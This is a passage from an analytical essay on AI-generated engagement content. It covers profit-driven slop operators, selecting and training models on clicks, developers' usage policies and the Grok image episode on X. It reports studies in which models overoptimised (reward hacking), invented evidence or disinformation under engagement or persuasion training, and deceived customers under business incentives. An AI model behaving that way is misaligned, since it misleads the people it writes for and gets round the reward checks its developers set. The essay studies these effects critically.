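A larger operation in Sri Lanka followed a similar pattern. *Hate for profit* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, identified 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups with a combined following of 1.6 million, though this may count some people more than once. More than 90% carried content about migration to the UK, most of it highly negative. The most popular AI image, with 123,000 likes, showed soldiers on the cliffs of Dover alongside a question about whether the military should secure the borders. The most viewed post overall,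 with 8.3 million views, showed a real anti-migrant rally.

The man behind the network, Geeth Sooriyapura, ran an online academy on earning money from Facebook, where he taught students that political subjects have the best chance of going viral quickly. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports that he claims to have earned $300,000. He told reporters that he targeted old people because they "don't like immigrants", according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). DeSmog's own investigation found Sri Lankan pages trying to make money from another British dispute, over energy policy.

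This business extends well beyond Britain. In November 2025, X began showing where accounts were based. 404 Media's *America’s Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* reported that "MAGA Nadine" was in Morocco and "Barron Trump News" was in Macedonia. The article blames payout programmes almost entirely. But an account's location doesn't show whether its owner uses AI or why they post, and some of the accounts were in Russia, where a political motive is at least as plausible as a financial one.

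### Telling money from other motives

People make AI content for many reasons besides platform pay. Garilao does it partly for fun. Politicians use it as campaign material. PBS reported, for example, that Trump shared a fake news segment about miracle "med-beds". The supplement company Rosabella used AI presenters to sell its products on TikTok, according to 404 Media's *AI Slop* page. Maldita's research on TikTok also points to accounts that stick to one political cause and can later be sold to a buyer who wants that audience.

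State propaganda is particularly hard to recognise from content alone. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) describes two clusters of AI YouTube channels that present the European Union as weakening and BRICS, a group of states that includes Russia and China, as growing stronger. The channels also published false reports of a naval clash between the Philippines and Malaysia. A government might pay for such videos, but an operator might equally make them because they attract viewers in Southeast Asia.

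How operators respond when a cause loses views is better evidence of their motives, because someone who wants money should be more willing to change sides than someone who cares about the cause. ISD notes that some of the Sri Lankan pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration. One page for a Mexican church suddenly switched to AI-generated anti-migrant posts, but this is weaker evidence because a different operator may have taken over the page.

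Among the ghost creators, a bearded host called "Felmon" attacked Trump on one YouTube channel until it stopped posting in May 2026, as fewer of its videos drew large audiences. A few weeks later he appeared on New York Reports, attacking Democrats. This shows that the host would read scripts for either side, as an actor does. Tani couldn't establish whether the same person ran both channels, so the operator may not have been willing to work for both sides.

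Tani traced much of the network to Caleb Chan, who had previously run a financial YouTube channel and a company that promised to make clients' products go viral. The company offered hosts as little as $26 a video. An internal dashboard tracked the channels' performance and labelled them "anti-Dem". Tani concluded that Chan was responding to audience demand, but the label could describe either the channels' target audience or their political aim.

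After Tani's article appeared, Chan confirmed the details but presented himself as a political publisher who had exposed "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). He had reason to describe himself that way rather than as a spammer. Operators usually reveal more in what they tell customers or students before anyone investigates them, so Sooriyapura's lessons are stronger evidence than Chan's statement. Payment records would be stronger still, as would a record of what an operator did after a platform stopped paying him.

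Sincere belief also doesn't prevent an operator from following the metrics. Chan may dislike progressive politicians and still have used a dashboard to choose which ones to attack and how. In that case, he ruled out some subjects because of his politics and chose among the rest partly by what the recommender rewarded.

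## What happens when engagement selects or trains the model's output directly?

The operators described so far read their metrics and then decided themselves what to ask a model for next. Software can shorten this loop in two ways. It can score many drafts and publish the one that is predicted to get the most engagement, while the generative model stays the same. Or a developer can use the scores to train the model to write high-scoring drafts.

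### Publishing the best of ten

Suppose a model writes a hostile draft one time in ten, and hostile drafts always get the most engagement in tests. An operator who publishes the first draft posts something hostile 10% of the time. If she generates ten drafts and publishes the one that tests best, her post is calm only when all ten are calm. The chance of that is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so about 65% of her posts are hostile even though the model hasn't changed.

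Suppose the developer then makes hostile drafts ten times rarer. With ten drafts per post, only about 10% of the operator's posts would be hostile. But she could get back to 65% by generating 105 drafts per post, which she can afford if drafts cost almost nothing.

Real tests are less reliable than this. In the original example, if her test picked a hostile draft only half the time when one was available, about 33% of her posts would be hostile, which is still more than three times the model's own rate.

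Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, has used engagement to select subject lines for its notification emails. It previously used the first few words of a user's post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that subject lines written by ChatGPT did no better overall, even with more careful prompts. In one test, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" got 56% of the click rate of the post's own opening, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get".

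Nextdoor's engineers then trained a reward model to predict which of two subject lines users would prefer. They used data from A/B tests, which had sent different lines to different groups of users. For each new post, the reward model selected either ChatGPT's line or the post's opening words. This raised user sessions by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%. For one health alert, it selected the original words, which conveyed more urgency than ChatGPT's summary.

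Choosing between two drafts limits how much selection can change the text, and the engineers also told ChatGPT to stay close to the user's own writing. Zeng and colleagues measured engagement, but not whether the winning lines were angrier or more alarming than the losing ones.

Selection also depends on how well software can predict what people will click. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) tested this with headlines from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown its readers different headlines for the same article. When asked which of two headlines it would click, a language model with 8 billion parameters matched the readers' choice only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on click records, the same model matched their choice 86.5% of the time. Anthropic's far more capable Claude Opus 5.5 managed 72.1% without that training.

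Jung and An used pairs with clearly different click rates, so the 86.5% figure overstates how well their model would separate two similar drafts. They also found that text helped predict likes on short videos but was almost useless for predicting watch time. An operator whose platform ranks by watch time would therefore gain less from scoring scripts this way.

### How Meta trained a model on clicks

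Selection has to be repeated for every post, whereas training changes what the model tends to write. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta did this with AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisements. An advertiser types a text, the tool suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which to use. Meta trained the model in three steps:

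1. The researchers collected about 7 million pairs of ads that had the same image, title and target audience but different text. Advertisers had written these texts by hand, and Facebook had shown each one at least 2,000 times.
2. They trained a reward model to give the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) a higher score.
3. AdLlama wrote new variations, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted AdLlama to make high-scoring text more likely.

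The reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. On pairs it hadn't seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time. Some of its errors may reflect noise in the click rates. Facebook's delivery system also helped determine who saw each version, so some differences in clicks may have come from the audience rather than the text.

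During reinforcement learning, the algorithm tried to maximise this quantity:

reward score − β × drift − α × length

Drift measures how far AdLlama's word choices have moved from those of the model it started as. The researchers penalised length because the model tended to write longer and longer ads. The numbers β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

Even with these penalties, the scores kept rising after the writing had started to get worse, with some of the text becoming repetitive or irrelevant. This is overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward model instead of getting better at the real task. The researchers therefore chose an earlier version of AdLlama, guided by a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

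### The trial on Facebook

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older AI tool trained to imitate a curated set of ads. Over ten weeks, AdLlama raised advertisers' click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% (p = 0.03). The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the increase of just under 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 per advertiser rather than 16.8), but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. Training on engagement can therefore increase how much AI text people publish, as well as how many clicks it gets.

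The trial didn't measure honesty or tone. Jiang and colleagues say future work could consider creativity and how well the model follows an advertiser's instructions about tone. They trained on clicks because purchases, which are usually what an advertiser wants, were too rare to give a clear signal. An ad that promises too much could get many clicks but few sales.

Advertisers also had to approve each variation. A shop has some reason to reject a false claim about its products, since customers may complain or ask for refunds. An operator who earns from views has less reason to reject one that gets clicks.

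### When nearly half the headlines are "shocking"

In *From What Works to Why It Works*, researchers at Yale trained a headline-writing model on test results for 23,437 Upworthy headlines. Before training, 0.7% of the model's headlines contained the word "shocking", and afterwards 43.7% did. The model also used more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary.

This is much stronger evidence about tone than the AdLlama trial, because the reward came from real readers and the researchers checked what the model wrote. But it doesn't show that readers want "shocking" in nearly half of all headlines. The clicks date from a time when the word was presumably much rarer, and readers may get tired of it. ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* similarly argues that readers learn to distrust the pattern. A model trained once on old clicks can't learn about that reaction.

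To fix this, the Yale researchers gave the model explanations of why headlines attract readers, such as a gap in the reader's knowledge or a focus on one person. Another language model proposed these explanations from the test results, and the researchers kept those that improved the headlines. Human judges preferred these headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those from ordinary training. The new headlines also contained less clickbait and hyperbole. Penalising clickbait directly didn't improve all the researchers' measures at once.

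The problem predates today's chatbots. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to write sensational headlines by rewarding it for resembling headlines that had drawn many comments. When the generator maximised only this reward, it produced unnatural phrases, so the researchers had to balance the reward against ordinary training on human-written headlines. Human judges then found 60.8% of its headlines sensational.

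A developer can also steer a model while it writes. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system in which one small model scores an unfinished headline for clickbait and another detects techniques that attract readers. The system uses both models to guide the next words.

Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, has used a language model to rewrite the titles of ordinary users' posts. *RedOne 2.0* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an online test over several weeks and millions of posts. The platform showed the new title to the creator as a suggestion or, for some of the traffic, used it directly. A measure of value to advertisers rose by 0.43%. Human reviewers classed 11.9% fewer titles as vague and 25.8% more as "interactive", a quality the researchers link to comments and shares.

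Writing for engagement made many titles clearer, but it could also remove the facts that made a post useful. One user had warned travellers not to buy the wrong transport card for Osaka and Kyoto. The model rewrote this as advice to avoid pitfalls on a Kansai trip and didn't mention the card. Zhao and colleagues say the model can "over optimize at the expense of essential details".

The effect of training is less clear here than in the Yale study, because the training rewards that Zhao and colleagues describe are mostly based on how well the model's answers match reference answers, not on clicks. Their results show what happened when a platform used a model to pursue engagement, but not how much of that came from training on engagement.

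### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether training models for an audience makes them less truthful. The title refers to competitive success that reduces alignment, which here means honest and safe behaviour.

They trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They told the models to write the social media post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts", and gave similar instructions for the other two tasks.

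GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 people, at least some of whom were fictional characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each article, the model in training wrote two posts, and each simulated person gave their thoughts on both and chose one to like.

El and Zou then used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever of two drafts most of the audience preferred. In the method they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

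Both methods usually made the models more popular. With text feedback, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time. El and Zou call this a 7.5% engagement boost, measured from an even 50% split.

They then asked GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to check the test outputs for problems:

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
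| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populist language in elections | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
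| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Most of the rates rose, even though the instructions asked the models to be faithful. The most widely quoted result, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test of 1,024 articles. Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57 after the same training, which was still slightly more than the trained Qwen produced.

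Some of the other increases involve very few posts. The 16.3% rise in the promotion of harmful behaviour reported in El and Zou's abstract is an increase from about 16 posts to 19. The abstract also pairs results from different models, a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama and a 22.3% rise in election disinformation for Qwen. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's sales pitches had almost no advantage, winning only 50.08% of their contests, but its rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half.

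### Did the models learn to lie?

El and Zou used a narrow test for disinformation, in which GPT-4o checked whether a text contained any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and Qwen or Llama, after text feedback, wrote that the bombing had killed 80 people. That is a real error, but the test would also flag a true number that a model had learned elsewhere, and it would miss a false accusation that contained no numbers.

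El and Zou tested for populism by looking for charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which a candidate can use without lying or attacking anyone. But one of their examples closely resembles the hostility that gets shared on Twitter and Facebook. Before training, a model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution. After training, it wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

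El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and where they lived. Two audiences, two models and two training methods gave eight comparisons for each problem. Populist language rose in all eight, while disinformation on social media rose in three and fell in five. The evidence that this kind of training makes campaign language more combative is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes social media posts less accurate.

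Selection alone probably can't explain Qwen's result either. Choosing one of two drafts can at most double how often a problem appears, because the winner can only have a problem if at least one of the drafts has it. Qwen's rate of unsupported numbers nearly tripled with text feedback. Training may have changed Qwen's style more broadly, for example by teaching it to write posts that sound more specific, which would tend to contain more numbers.

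The AI judge's labels agreed with human ones on 88 of 100 sampled texts, though it was less reliable about the encouragement of unsafe acts. El and Zou ran the judge three times on each set of outputs, but the variation they report doesn't include repeated training, which might have given different results.

The simulated audience is a bigger problem. A model's stated choice can be a poor guide to what readers click, at least for headlines. The untrained model in Jung and An's study favoured headlines with questions, which got fewer clicks. They also cite earlier research in which simulated readers exaggerated the effects of rewriting a headline. In El and Zou's experiment, every simulated person had to like one of the two posts, whereas most people on a real feed ignore most posts. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more about a subject and punish invented claims.

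### Newer experiments with persuasion

Later researchers have tested for falsehoods more carefully, though still with simulated audiences. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A language model played the prosecutor and tried to persuade another model, playing a juror, to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check for invented claims more reliably than by looking for new numbers.

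Researchers trained two small Qwen models with a reward that depended almost entirely on how far a juror's belief moved towards conviction. With a stubborn juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also invented more claims when the researchers tested them on selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which weren't part of the training.

Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with changes in belief, but logical arguments were also associated with larger changes. The reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion, so training could favour whichever worked and was easiest to find.

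Some of the invented claims were probably not deliberate. When the researchers asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, the models accepted more of them after training than before. Wei and colleagues then taught the models to recognise such claims almost perfectly, but the models still used dishonest tactics nearly as often.

Persuading a juror also differs from getting a click, because people can click on a headline or reply to a post without believing it. A model trained on engagement might therefore learn to provoke people instead of convincing them. The same model played the juror and checked the prosecutor's tactics, so its blind spots could have affected both the reward and the measurements.

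Another experiment found a much smaller effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested AI agents in situations where honesty conflicted with a business's interests, such as when a customer was owed a refund. Training that favoured the business raised one model's rate of deception from 21% to 23–25%, while training that favoured honesty lowered it to 17–18%. These estimates are imprecise; for one kind of honesty training, the confidence interval for the change in deception ran from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 14.

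The two experiments differ in their models, tasks and training methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. In the Old Bailey experiment, the model kept trying new arguments and was rewarded for those that worked. In the training that produced the 23 to 25% figures, the agent learned from a fixed set of examples or comparisons, which gave it less opportunity to discover new ways to deceive.

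Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent the dishonesty. Describing the forbidden tactics in the instructions and training on honest examples both helped at first, but the effect faded as the models continued to learn from the juror. Subtracting points for each dishonest tactic worked better, and after training with this penalty the models used about 55% fewer such tactics than at the start. Pressure on the juror fell more than distortion of the facts did.

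The penalty made the models less persuasive than they would otherwise have become. With the penalty, the smaller model moved the juror's belief 27% further than before training, compared with about 76% further without it, though the two runs also used different instructions. Combining the penalty with honest examples from a stronger model improved both honesty and persuasion. But someone still has to decide to add the penalty, and an operator who earns money only from engagement would lose views by doing so.

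## Do developers' policies or platform rewards decide what gets made?

An operator who earns from engagement has little reason to make her model more honest, so limits on what it will produce mostly come from its developer. People disagree about how much those limits matter.

The strong form of the claim that platform rewards matter more than developers' policies is that policies hardly matter, because operators make whatever the recommender rewards and switch models if theirs refuses. A weaker form is that policies limit what operators can make, and operators choose within those limits based on what the recommender rewards.

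### Choosing from what a model will produce

The weaker form describes an operator who maximises profit within a limit:

published output = the x in A with the highest value of (expected reward from x − cost of x)

Here A is the set of outputs the model will produce. The developer determines A through training, filters and bans, while the platform determines the expected reward through ranking and payments.

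Suppose an operator can make four kinds of video, with these expected profits:

| Video | Expected profit |
| --- | --- |
| Fake clip of a politician | $50 |
| Angry commentary on the news | $40 |
| Monkey doing housework | $38 |
| History of a canal | $10 |

With no limits on the model, she makes fake clips. If the developer blocks those, she switches to angry commentary. The developer's rule stopped the fake clips, but the platform's reward determined what she made instead. If the platform then changes its ranking so that angry commentary earns her only $30, she switches to the monkey, even though the model's limits haven't changed. A rule against canal videos would have had no effect, because she wasn't going to make any.

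Suppose a second model will make the fake clips, but using it costs an extra $5 per video. She would still earn $45, so she switches, and the first developer's rule doesn't change what she makes. The rule would work only if switching cost her more than $10. The strong form therefore assumes that switching nearly always costs little. Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, make this assumption more plausible because the developer can't monitor requests or close accounts.

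A written rule alone doesn't reduce A. If the model still complies with forbidden requests, the rule deters people only through the risk of losing their accounts, which an operator can treat as a business expense.

### What developers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid deceit, fraud, scams, spam and impersonation. They also forbid political campaigning, election interference, and the use of a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". No rule covers content that is merely infuriating or made only to collect views.

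In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that "Tweet and Instagram generators" were not allowed, according to the policy's list of past changes. The current rules contain no such ban.

OpenAI's rule on political campaigning applies to all users, not just official campaigns. Its help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines campaigning as making or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, either directly or by implication. The rule covers social media posts and comments, but OpenAI allows people to get help with speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver.

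Other developers set different limits. Midjourney, an image generator company, tells users not to create images for political campaigns, to influence an election or to spread misinformation, as quoted in *OpenAI Usage Policies* by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google bans sexually explicit content from its image model Nano Banana and watermarks the model's pictures, according to *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, a non-profit research group. Elon Musk's company xAI puts more of the burden on users. Its terms make them responsible for whatever its chatbot Grok produces, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

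OpenAI's rules are the most detailed of these. Applied to content that operators have actually published, whichever tools they used, they would probably work out like this:

| Content | Rule that applies | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A monkey in human situations, or a house shaped like a rooster | None | Allowed |
| An invented story that Walmart is closing hundreds of stores in California | Deceit | Forbidden |
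| A realistic fake video of Keir Starmer in Islamic dress | Likeness without consent, impersonation | Forbidden |
| Soldiers on the cliffs of Dover, with a question about securing the border | Political campaigning, if it implies support for a party | Probably allowed |
| Scripts attacking Democratic politicians, for paid actors to read | Political campaigning, with an exception for remarks a person delivers | Unclear |
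| Hundreds of similar pictures a day | Spam | Forbidden in some cases |

Developers' policies mostly cover lies, fakes and organised politics, so they permit a lot of rage-bait. An operator can take a true story about a rude customer or a council's new parking charges and ask a model for the most infuriating version. The very popular monkey and pet channels in Kapwing's study don't appear to break any of these rules.

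Bulk publishing is also hard for a developer to forbid. OpenAI's policy doesn't define spam, and a request for a picture of a cabin looks the same whether someone wants it for a birthday card or for their two-hundredth post of the day. A developer can see how many pictures an account requests, but it usually can't see where they are posted. To prevent most AI slop, it would have to refuse ordinary requests from customers who aren't publishing in bulk.

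### What developers catch

Published misuse cases mostly concern operations that deceive people about who is speaking. *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes how OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to an influence operation from China. The operation wrote posts for X and Bluesky on both sides of divisive American issues and generated profile pictures for its accounts.

OpenAI found these accounts after a lead from Meta. A platform can see which accounts post together, but a developer mainly sees the requests to its model. Someone who takes both sides for money could make very similar requests, so OpenAI might not have been able to identify the operation's purpose from the text alone.

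A developer can report only the misuse it finds, so reported cases don't show how much it misses. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that its detection has improved since 2024. But even perfect detection wouldn't stop the monkey content, because that content isn't misuse.

A ban can also send the operator to another model. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the start-up Delphi from its platform. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for a political group that supported him. The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reports that the group planned to try again with an open-source model. The strong form predicts this move, although a plan doesn't prove that the replacement worked equally well.

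### What happened when Grok's limits changed

X provided a much larger test in the winter of 2025–26. Users could reply to a photo asking Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many asked it to undress the person shown.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, and that 81% of those people were women. On 9 January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. On 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of images showed people in minimal attire. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that X announced measures on 14 January to stop Grok from undressing real people. The share had fallen before that announcement, which suggests that some limits were already working.

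These limits applied to the generator, not to X's ranking or its payments to creators. In two weeks, one kind of image on X fell from about half of the total to less than a tenth, which suggests that developers' policies matter.

The filters may not account for the whole fall in the share of images showing people in minimal attire. Verified users generated 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards, so the requests may have changed because the users did. But this could explain the whole fall only if, before the paywall, fewer than 10% of verified users' images showed people in minimal attire, compared with about 65% of everyone else's, which would be a very large difference between two groups using the same tool.

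The share could also have fallen without better filters, because the fad was ending or users were getting nervous. Firstpost cites an analysis by Peryton Intelligence, a digital forensics firm, that found use of the feature peaked around 2 January, a week before the paywall. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Musk warned the next day that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

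CIR's comparison between developers supports the case for filters. CIR found that other tools with basic safeguards, such as ChatGPT and Nano Banana, had been "far less visibly abused at scale". People could also post pictures from those tools to X, so the potential audience was the same. But Grok was much more convenient, since it worked inside the conversation and published its own answers. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of putting the generator in the feed.

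The companies also chose that placement. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* dates the start of the surge in sexualised images to 31 December, when Musk shared a bikini picture of himself that Grok had made. AI Forensics describes the requests as growing throughout December, so Musk's post may have accelerated an existing trend. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute.

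The limits had a clearer effect on what appeared on X than on what people made. AI Forensics found that on 20 January Grok could still generate sexualised images of people, and Grok's website had been producing more explicit material than the version on X. Some users may have moved to the website.

Most of these users also seem to have had little to do with payout programmes. In the AI Forensics data, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts, and many targeted women without their consent. Someone who wants to humiliate a stranger may give up when the most convenient tool refuses, but an operator whose income depends on a forbidden picture has more reason to look for another tool. The Grok case is therefore strong evidence that policies matter in general, but weaker evidence that they matter for people who publish for a living.

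### Limits on real people's faces

OpenAI and Meta have also set limits on likenesses in their own apps. When OpenAI launched the video app Sora in September 2025, users could generate clips of themselves and let others generate clips of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allowed this, and people made clips of him shoplifting computer chips at Target, according to *OpenAI and Meta launch social video apps*. OpenAI soon tightened its rules on anime and other characters after the companies that owned them complained.

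Meta tried the opposite default for pictures, with a feature that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in an AI image (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, 2026). Privacy advocates and representatives of celebrities objected that people should not have to opt out. Meta withdrew the feature within days (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*).

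A company can evidently block a kind of output very quickly, at least in its own tool. Without counts of similar images from before and after, these cases don't show whether people made such images with other tools. In both cases, the pressure came from people with rights to a character or a face. Nobody has a similar legal claim over an angry post about parking charges, so developers face less pressure to restrict it.

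### Do people simply go elsewhere?

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied this question for fake sexual images of real people. In late April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill making it a federal crime to publish such images without consent. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, shut down after a service provider withdrew.

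The researchers counted weekly posts, requests and new contributors on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the vote and the shutdown, they built a "synthetic control" for each forum, a weighted mix of the site's other pornography categories chosen to match the deepfake category's earlier trend. After both events, deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimated level on all three forums.

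This looks like displacement, but the increase on three surviving forums may not have made up for the posts people would otherwise have made on MrDeepfakes. Activity on one forum also began to rise before either event. Image generators were improving throughout 2025 too, which could have increased deepfakes without increasing the other categories in the mixture.

The shutdown removed a place to publish rather than a tool, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the surviving forums were taking images down, so their study is indirect evidence about developers' policies. But it suggests that a restriction in one place has limited effect when people can continue elsewhere and don't expect consequences.

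Sora's closure seems a more direct test of whether people switch tools, since it removed a popular generator. However, the early figures come from a week when Sora was still running and its users had no need to leave. A week after OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, the rival app Kling had 4% more weekly users, an average of 2.6 million, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). That is a gain of about 100,000 people, while Sora had averaged 4.7 million monthly users in March. Anyone who wanted an alternative could already use Kling, which had 7.8 million monthly users.

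### When the reward changes

A matching test of reward would change what a platform pays for and keep the generator the same. There is less evidence of that kind about AI content. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, reporting on a 2024 404 Media investigation, describes people in countries such as India, Vietnam and Indonesia who made pictures with Microsoft's image generator and posted dozens a day, hoping to be invited to Facebook's bonus programme for creators. One of them earned $431 from a picture of a train made of leaves.

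The developer's role is unusually easy to separate from the platform's here, because Microsoft supplied the generator while the money came from Facebook. Microsoft had no obvious reason to forbid pictures of a leafy train, and they were worth making in quantity only because Facebook paid for reactions to them. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encouraged creators to use AI tools for "high-quality content" and acted against those who used inauthentic engagement.

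However, the account doesn't compare pages before and after the bonus began, so it shows why people posted these pictures but not how many they would have posted without the bonus. The best measurement of how people respond to such rewards is still the Kenyan experiment that paid writers by the click, and those writers didn't use generative models. An operator who can change subject by changing a prompt should be able to respond at least as easily, but no equally good experiment has tested that.

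The weaker form of the claim fits this evidence well for most commercial slop. Nearly any image generator would make both the starving children and the rooster-shaped houses that Gyan Abhishek compared for his students, so developers' policies had little influence on which got made. The strong form goes too far, because what developers permit made a large difference to undressed images on X. Policy probably matters most where the forbidden output is easy to recognise, such as a naked body, and where the alternative tool is less convenient.

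Limits on individual outputs can also fail to control a whole process. In *Moloch's Bargain*, for example, one model added more unsupported figures after training, despite instructions to stay faithful to the facts.

### Companies that own the generator and the feed

Usually one company limits what a model will produce and another sets the platform's reward. A company that runs both the model and the platform can forbid an output, rank it low, or do neither.

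OpenAI designed Sora as both a generator and a feed. *The Sora feed philosophy* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the ranking would favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, as well as posts by people the user was connected to. Users could also tell the recommender what they were in the mood for. The company excluded from the feed "low quality content where the primary purpose is engagement bait". Its usage policies for models contain no such rule, so it restricted the distribution of engagement bait but not its production.

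The ranking relied on more familiar signals, which could include views, likes, comments, an author's followers and past engagement with her posts, as well as remixes, in which one user adapts another's video, and requests to see less of something. OpenAI said it used these signals to predict what a user might like "to see and riff off of". Such a feed could still reward makers for popularity, but it would favour posts that others could build on.

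The tool itself affected what people made. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, members of the team recalled testing "cameos", which let users put themselves into generated videos. They said that within days the internal feed consisted entirely of cameos. The testers were using a new way to put one another in silly situations, and presumably weren't trying to earn money from views.

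Sora passed a million downloads but had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States by January 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies use the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of scarce computing power. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) also describes Sora as unprofitable.

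Sora's failure is poor evidence that a feed can't reward creativity. People may have tired of the videos, but OpenAI also had more profitable uses for its chips. The Associated Press, in Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), describes Sora as an attempt to capture the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos attract. If Sora had survived, advertisers might have put pressure on its stated aims.

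Meta's Vibes, a feed that contains only AI-generated videos, started in the same month as Sora and outlasted it. *Introducing Vibes* (Meta, 2025) presented it as a place to find inspiration, make videos and remix other people's. Vibes reached Europe that November, and *Bringing Vibes to Europe* (Meta, 2025) again emphasised creativity and self-expression. By early 2026, Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, according to Social Media Today.

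PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reports that, according to Meta's managers, people were making more than ten times as much media in the Meta AI app after Vibes launched, and use was growing every week. This suggests that people generate more when they have an audience for it. But Vibes also brought new creation tools and a good deal of publicity, and Meta chose which figures to give investors.

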